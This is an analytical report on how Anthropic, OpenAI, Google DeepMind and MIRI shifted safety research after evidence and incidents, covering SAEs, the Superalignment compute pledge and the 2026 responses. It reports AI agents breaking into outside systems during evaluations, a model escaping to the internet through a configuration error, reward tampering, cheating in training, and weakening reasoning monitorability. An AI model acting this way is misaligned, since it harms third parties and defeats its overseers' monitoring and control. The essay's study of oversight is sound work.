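Anthropic may have persisted with SAEs either because its public goal made them too hard to abandon or because its own results justified continuing. The goal specifies an outcome but not a method, so Anthropic could have dropped SAEs entirely and still kept its promise. Only some of the negative evidence about SAEs counted against interpretability as a whole.

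Anthropic's methods did change. On its page about the interpretability team, Anthropic describes early work on mapping the mechanisms inside models and a growing emphasis on applying its methods to real models. Google DeepMind's team moved in a similar direction. The public goal therefore doesn't seem to have kept Anthropic from changing its techniques, though it may have protected the budget for interpretability in general.

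The language-based method and the Jacobian lens came more than a year after Amodei's essay, so they can't have been his reason for continuing the research. When he wrote it in April 2025, Anthropic had the hidden-goal experiment, early successes in tracing the steps of a model's reasoning, and a small advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. These results justified more research but gave little support for expecting reliable detection of most problems within about two years.

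On balance, justified persistence is the better explanation for the broad agenda. The methods found faults in real models, and Anthropic replaced or supplemented the tools that had done badly. The evidence does not show that the 2027 goal is within reach. Nearly all of it comes from Anthropic's own staff and consists of cases where a method found something. Whether the methods can find "most model problems" also depends on the cases where they found nothing, which are much harder to count.

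Anthropic's records of staff and compute would help to show whether results or the goal drove its decisions. If results did, Anthropic should have moved staff and compute to the methods that won fair comparisons. If the goal did, it should have maintained the interpretability budget even after failures.

A blind test would help more. One group would plant problems in models, and equally skilled teams would look for them, some with interpretability tools and some without. The test would have to be large. If a team found 12 of 20 planted problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 36% to 81%, so the result would not establish that the team could find most such problems. If the tools added nothing in a large test and Anthropic kept the same budget, its public commitment would become the more likely explanation for that decision. How Anthropic acts at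 the deadline will also be informative, especially if it defines success before it sees the results.

Any shift by Anthropic away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be dated only roughly. Strong evidence against SAEs appeared in early 2025, and by May 2026 the company's most prominent new method was not an SAE. If most of the effort had moved by then, it moved within about 15 months of the evidence. However, Anthropic has not announced that it is leaving SAEs, and its researchers still use SAE features to check other methods. There was no shift away from interpretability as a whole.

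### Goals that Anthropic can revise

Anthropic has since published more specific goals. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the roadmap as a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". If its models reach the policy's threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals, but not to achieving them.

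In the May 2026 version of the Roadmap, Anthropic set a target of 1 October 2026 for systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour that use interpretability findings. It also committed to validating its methods on deliberately misaligned models and publishing the results. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has met this goal by reading the reports that accompany new models. The goal is far easier to meet than the 2027 one, because Anthropic had already used interpretability in its audit of Opus 4.6 and the Roadmap does not require a particular detection rate.

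Other research goals concern security and misuse. Anthropic wants to have, by January 2027, a largely automated internal method of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Unlike the 2027 interpretability goal, this one includes a standard of comparison.

Anthropic describes the Roadmap as a "forcing function" that helps departments coordinate. It says the goals may change as its understanding improves, but that it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot carry them out. It also promises to report whether it meets each goal, and keeps an archive of earlier versions.

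In May 2026, Anthropic moved the first phase of some ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that broader security improvements would bring larger benefits. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical of one idea, isolated computer networks, for the next year or two. It made this change ten days before the deadline, but outsiders can see both dates and judge the reasons. The same month, Anthropic decided not to set a new goal for data retention because it thought internal processes would provide enough pressure, a claim that outsiders have little means of checking.

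Revisable goals make it easier to respond to evidence, but they make each promise less dependable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the change from version 2.2 to 3.0 had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic accepted this damage to its reputation, which makes it less likely that concern for its reputation alone would keep it on a failing research agenda.

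### OpenAI's goal of readable reasoning

OpenAI's case concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-authored a mid-2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's researchers had therefore warned publicly that the method might stop working.

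On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

OpenAI still called preserving the usefulness of written reasoning a core goal of its research programme, but also stressed the need for auditing methods that don't rely on that reasoning. At the same time, it extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, which required significant computing power.

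Continued monitoring is easy to justify because a weakened safeguard can still catch some problems and OpenAI has not announced a replacement. The goal of preserving readable reasoning differs in that its success depends partly on how OpenAI designs and trains its models, so the company can influence the result in a way that Google DeepMind could not with its SAE tests. OpenAI still released a model that moved away from this goal.

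Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's looped design, which reuses some of the model's layers. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitoring standard.

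OpenAI's stated goal has no deadline and no minimum level, so critics can show that Astra is worse than its predecessor but not that OpenAI has failed. They can still use the goal to hold the company to account, and the resulting reputational pressure favours restoring readable reasoning, which is useful only if that is still possible. OpenAI published the adverse evidence only in September 2026 and has not said how much effort will move to other auditing methods, so it is too early to measure a reallocation lag. A minimum level set before the next model is ready would make it much clearer when the goal had failed.

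## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute to Superalignment

OpenAI has set no fixed amount of staff or compute for its current goal of keeping its models' reasoning readable. By contrast, in July 2023 it pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead this research and disbanded the team less than a year later, although no result had shown that the research was failing.

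### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent.

The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded any it acquired later. The money and chips were for a technical problem, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not promise the whole fifth to one team.

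Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In an interview on episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike gave mid-2027 as the deadline for solving the problem. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To make sure this system was safe, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge its output, and would search its behaviour and internal activity for problems. It would also test the whole procedure on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Such a plan depends on compute far more than most safety research does.

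The pledge also attracted people. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike wrote that 20% was "not a small amount" and that most of his earlier alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI also urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to start. Anyone who did so took on the burden of switching immediately, while OpenAI could provide the compute later.

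### How much compute the pledge covered

Some reports made the pledge sound larger than it was. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the four years the period for acquiring the compute instead of using it. Quartz later described it as 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Under either description the amount would grow with the company, but the original pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023.

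The original wording left the amount unclear. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), an unnamed person familiar with the team's work said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the last year.

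Let C be the amount of computing that the 2023 stock could do in one year. The three readings then give these totals:

- 20% in each year: 4 × 0.20C = 0.8C
- 5% in each year: 4 × 0.05C = 0.2C
- 1% in each of three years, then 17%: 3 × 0.01C + 0.17C = 0.2C.

The first total is four times as large as the others. The second and third are equal but differ in timing, which matters greatly to a research team. After ten months, roughly how long Superalignment lasted, the team would have received about 17% of C on the first reading, 4% on the second and less than 1% on the third.

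The word "secured" is also ambiguous. It could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make C larger on every reading.

A fixed allotment would quickly shrink as a share of the company's total compute as that total grew. Suppose the total triples every year, a rate assumed here for illustration and not taken from OpenAI. An allotment equal to 20% of the 2023 stock would then be 0.20 / 3^t of the total after t years, and one equal to 5% would be 0.05 / 3^t.

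| Years since the pledge | Total stock (2023 = 1) | Share if the allotment is 20% of the 2023 stock | Share if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If the stock only doubled each year, the larger allotment would still be down to 2.5% of the total after three years.

This gives a company a strong reason to delay. Providing 0.2C would take a fifth of OpenAI's capacity in the first year but less than 1% in the fourth. Compute that arrives in the fourth year is much less useful to the researchers, because they aimed to solve the problem by the end of that year and would have little time to learn from large experiments.

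### From the pledge to the dissolution

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between budget meetings, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

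The sources said they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. Because they were anonymous, outsiders can't judge how much each of them knew. Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

Their evidence is stronger on how OpenAI treated the pledge than on whether it broke the pledge's literal terms. A team due 5% a year would also have received far less than 20% after ten months. But the rejected requests and the lack of any agreed way to calculate the amount suggest that OpenAI's managers did not treat the pledge as a budget the team could draw on.

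The team's position weakened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Most of the staff sided with Altman, and he soon returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he formally stayed at the company for another six months. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said access got worse after the dispute, but one said the problems had existed from the start. Both accounts may be right, in which case the dispute worsened a shortage that the company's priorities had already caused.

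Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, according to Wccftech, and Leike explained his own three days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and thought that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

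### OpenAI's account of the promise

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn took their post to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe.

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research and, if not, what percentage it was spending. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported his letter but gave no figure for the compute used so far. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman then wrote that the commitment was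 for "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI had some basis for saying the commitment extended beyond one team, since it had expected many teams to contribute. But the original pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had presented its other safety work as separate. If all safety work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet the pledge by testing and protecting its current products, without any further research on superintelligence. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so readers could easily take it as a promise about the company's present compute.

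The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027. If the pledge is read as allowing most of the compute to come in the final year, OpenAI could still literally fulfill it. To verify that, outsiders would need to know how much compute the company had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts toward the pledge, and how much compute each has used.

### Why the pledge did not lock OpenAI in

No research finding ended the programme. The one result Kahn describes, a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, was a success. Altman and Brockman may have been right that testing current models is more useful, but that view about research strategy would have been just as reasonable when OpenAI made the pledge. Nothing public had lowered the expected value of another year's work on Superalignment's agenda. The people there to argue for the work had changed, and so had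 the way OpenAI's leaders ranked it against products.

There is therefore no adverse evidence from which to measure how long OpenAI took to reallocate resources. It disbanded the team about ten months after the pledge, roughly as long as the longest estimate of the time Google DeepMind took to move away from sparse autoencoders. Only Google DeepMind had evidence to respond to, so the similar speed of the two changes doesn't show that both companies responded well to evidence.

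Compute can create lock-in, as when a group is halfway through a long training run that would be worthless if stopped. A promise of future compute creates much less lock-in, because a company can use the chips for almost anything else it does. OpenAI could train or run commercial models on any chip it withheld from Superalignment, and that alternative became more valuable as it gained customers.

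Only concern for its reputation could therefore hold OpenAI to the pledge, and that pressure was weak too. The amount was too vague for outsiders to show that OpenAI had missed it. The people who knew the most also had reason to keep quiet, because departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity for criticising OpenAI. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that it was changing the agreements. In the earlier calculation of the reputational damage from abandoning a public goal, both the vagueness and the agreements lower the chance that outsiders will notice a failure. That would make a company slower to abandon a goal openly, but more able to stop funding it without saying so.

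A firmer commitment would state an amount of compute for each quarter, let the head of the team use it without further approval, and require the company to publish how much the team had used. But such a guarantee could also keep a failing method going. OpenAI had partly dealt with this risk by promising the compute for a problem rather than a particular method, and by saying that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially", so the team could have dropped a method that did badly and kept its compute.

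### Where the people and projects went

Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its research. Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI may have improved matters by moving the researchers into its broader research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. There is a reasonable case for such a move, since alignment methods are useful only if the people who train models adopt them, and researchers who work alongside those people have a better chance of persuading them. They may also get access to newer models and larger budgets than a separate team can.

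Some of the work continued, and OpenAI still does alignment research, including research on monitoring models' written reasoning. BTW Media's *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Superalignment had published safety research and given millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers. Those researchers could use the grants without the team.

Other expertise went to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, and Sutskever formed a rival AI company the same year. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described Superalignment's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term". Loss of faith in the agenda was therefore not his reason for leaving. When researchers take an agenda to another company, the field loses less than their former employer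 does, but the new company may not be able to apply their methods to the old one's models.

Testimony at the same trial suggests that a researcher offered another job may not be able to continue the same work. Rosie Campbell had been on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Its members could look for other positions in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. The newspaper also dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but reports published at the time place it in May.

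Campbell testified for Musk about her own experience, so her testimony can't show what happened to most of the Superalignment researchers. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and the verdict does not settle whether the company delivered the promised compute.

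The fairest test of the optimistic view would be to follow the 25 or so people OpenAI reassigned. If most were still working on supervising much more capable systems a year later, with at least as much compute as before, the company had changed its structure more than its research agenda. If most had moved to testing products before release, OpenAI had shifted their effort away from that research. Publications alone would not settle the question, because companies keep much of their research private and a paper published after a team closes may describe earlier work.

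### The mission alignment team

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed another team in recent weeks and transferred its seven employees elsewhere. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

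OpenAI confirmed that the members of its mission alignment team now had other roles, according to Ropek's TechCrunch article *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Accounts of the team's work differ. The article quotes OpenAI's description of a team that worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical research. Another version of the article's opening, which Ftrain quotes, describes a team that explained the company's mission to the public and to its own employees. Platformer's account is closer to the second version.

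Despite its similar name, this team was not a successor to Superalignment. It was less than a third of the size, and none of these reports mentions a compute pledge or a technical problem that it was supposed to solve. Achiam also kept some responsibility for the subject. He testified in May 2026 that he works on deploying advanced AI safely in the future and on keeping the world safe from it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI may be giving its mission less attention, but the closure is weak evidence that it stopped any line of technical safety research.

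## How OpenAI and Anthropic redirected effort after the July 2026 incidents

Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities because of experiments, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to respond to real incidents in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

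Both companies stopped some of their work within weeks. It is less clear whether the incidents also changed what their researchers work on.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

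A second reason for caution followed on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that Astra, then still in development, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Work on customer-facing products had continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

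OpenAI also moved compute to monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that this took about 20% as much compute as the monitored activity. That is less than the fifth of its compute that OpenAI had pledged to Superalignment, because it is 20% of a much smaller total. If the monitored activity used 30% of the company's compute, for example, monitoring would take another 6%. This compute is also used to run a safeguard, whereas the pledge was for research.

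In September a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found.

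On 28 September, during this second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and set no date for reaching that standard. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

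Some of these ideas became company practice within two months. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development or deployment. It had also concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the incidents the company stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By 31 August both sets of evaluations were running again under new safeguards. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some high-risk environments remained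 paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring tool.

According to the same account, Anthropic moved far more people, transferring about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Anthropic dates the effort to early April, more than three months before it disclosed the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of engineers as part of the response to them. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers had stayed for two and a half months, the transfer would have amounted to about 31 person-years of work.

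Anthropic said it made the April decision because its exposure had grown. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using far more autonomous agents internally. That month it also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about four weeks, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, including tasks that a model could complete by cheating.

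At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was at least six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

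### Pauses, transfers and research agendas

A pause stops work for a time. A transfer gives people or compute a different task, perhaps only temporarily. In a change of research agenda, a group gives up one theory of how to make AI safer and spends most of its effort on another. The companies' own accounts support the following classification.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step | Kind | Stated reason |
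|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Product engineers and some researchers work on security and related problems | Transfer | Growing exposure to attack |
| From late July | OpenAI | Model use in research clusters stops where models could run code or reach the internet | Pause | Hugging Face incident |
| Summer, after the incidents | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments stop | Pause | Its own incidents |
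| 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard stops | Pause | Astra's cyber capability |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning stops for two weeks, and the largest run waits until 28 August | Pause | The incident and Astra's capability |
| About 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of the most capable models stops | Pause | A new breach |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining moves to January, and over 100 more staff move to safety work | Pause and transfer | A higher safety standard |

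The pauses that followed the July incidents are well documented. The evidence that the incidents led to staff transfers is weaker, because both of Anthropic's large transfers had other stated causes. OpenAI describes "substantial engineering work" on its research systems, which must have occupied many people, but it does not say how many or which teams they came from.

Neither company reported changing its research agenda. OpenAI wrote that it was applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of training and building on research already under way. It credited Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of work. Anthropic has been building tools to catch cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that tended to cheat. Without a switch to a new agenda, there is no reallocation lag to measure, though more money or urgency for an existing agenda can still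 matter a great deal.

The most lasting change was procedural. A rule requiring a safety review before each stage can stay in force after the alarm that prompted it fades, and may eventually create demand for different research. For example, if OpenAI has to supply evidence of good behaviour before every large run, methods that produce such evidence become more valuable to it.

### Incidents compared with papers

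OpenAI paused some work immediately after it discovered the attack and announced its wider response 29 days later. Google DeepMind's team took up to ten months to shift most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, and academic researchers took up to eight years to move towards other problems after the critiques of adversarial-example defences. These response times are not directly comparable, because stopping a training run takes one decision and no new skills, while changing a research agenda requires people who can do the new work.

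Delay is also more harmful after an incident. In the earlier example, waiting a month before a justified switch lost only about 0.03 researcher-years per person. A company that waits a month after its agents have broken into another company's systems risks a second break-in. Even a company with no inertia should therefore act faster after such an incident than after a disappointing experiment.

Some of the fast responses did not require harm to an outsider. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described an earlier pause in the internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff had seen failures that existing evaluations did not capture, so OpenAI cut off access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited use. The August pause on some Astra work followed an assessment of the model's capabilities. OpenAI had set the capability threshold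 in advance, which made it easier to act on a test result. However, the attack on Hugging Face had happened less than three weeks earlier and may also have contributed to the decision.

Anthropic's preliminary investigation of the incidents found two main alignment failures, both of which it had described in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models. One was motivated reasoning, in which models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. If those reports count as the first strong adverse evidence, Anthropic responded more slowly than the dates of the incidents suggest. But it had already worked for months on training faults that it thinks contribute to such behaviour, so the incidents seem to have added urgency to work already in progress.

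### Why an incident can act faster

An incident involves people the company cannot ignore, such as Hugging Face, which was harmed in this case, whereas a poor result for sparse autoencoders concerned mainly the researchers who used them. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports that US lawmakers called for new measures and discusses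 a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

Before an incident, managers see a security project as money and time taken from research. Afterwards, they can compare that cost with the harm another breach would cause. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its response. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company described its later pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. That uncertainty would normally be a reason to carry on, so the pause is reasonable evidence that the company took the breach seriously.

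Senior people also have the authority to act at once. Researchers who publish a paper usually have to persuade others one at a time, and may have no say over their projects. After the attack, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders could stop a training run that might have continued despite several hundred papers. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and two months later his own company, Anthropic, delayed a model.

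It is uncertain how much the July incidents influenced that delay. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Both accounts could be true, because an event can change what leaders worry about without being the reason for a particular decision. Anthropic has an interest in appearing to act before it has to, but its April transfer came before the incidents, which makes its explanation more credible.

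### Effort that follows the latest event

Redirecting effort quickly after an incident is a disadvantage if it draws effort away from a more important problem. As an invented example, suppose that hazard A causes one unit of harm every year, while hazard B has a 2% chance each year of causing 1,000 units and gives no warning. The expected annual harm is 1 unit from A and 20 from B, but an organisation that always works on whatever went wrong most recently would probably spend decades on A. AI safety researchers often worry about hazards like B, for which the first clear incident might come too late.

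The responses of summer 2026 dealt largely with cyber evaluations, isolated test environments and monitoring, where the incidents had exposed weaknesses. OpenAI built a new test from the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat that failure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The research model's breach in September resulted from a different kind of fault.

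Planning ahead doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's April effort strengthened its internal systems but, by its own account, missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened. Responding to an event can therefore correct a plan, though it can also distort one. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues more generally that Amodei has to assume good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what is coming. If he is right, companies could fix every fault that an incident reveals and still neglect the research they need most.

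One way to reduce this risk is to study the cause of an incident as well as its details. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model attacked simulated systems outside its test environment. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, neither of which occurred in the July incidents. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment links a fault in training to a wider range of dangers than the incidents showed, although Anthropic cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment and that future incidents may have different causes.

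## MIRI's two changes of direction and the grants that spanned them

OpenAI and Anthropic could move staff or stop a training run without a donor's permission. Nonprofits, however, usually depend on grants, and a multi-year grant could hold a group to a plan that has already failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is a useful test of this idea. In 2020 it won its largest grant yet, and later that year it announced that its main research programme had largely failed. About three years later it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

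In 2013 MIRI turned to full-time technical research on an agenda called Agent Foundations. Many theories treat an intelligent agent as separate from its surroundings, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, too small to model all of it, and would have to reason about itself. MIRI wanted mathematics that covers this case. One problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too long to check, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that solutions were meant to clear up basic confusions before developers had to rely on the concepts, and would not directly show anyone how to build a safe system.

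### The 2016 review and the grants that followed

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, found this research hard to judge and set up an unusually thorough review in 2016. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, shared the reviewing with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

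The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. All the leading AI systems have since been built with deep learning, so that warning looks stronger now.

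MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, a bad review was weak evidence against the agenda. But if only an agenda's own researchers can assess it, it is also very hard for anyone else to show that it is failing.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant to support researchers with unusual views, reward MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, and allow for the chance that its own assessment was wrong. It said renewing the grant after two years would probably require a stronger case for the agenda, impressive results from a newer line of work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

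The next grant came sooner, in October 2017, and was for $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* grant page, an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, close to the sum Open Philanthropy had earlier rejected. Most of the advice it received still left it sceptical, but it now thought that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

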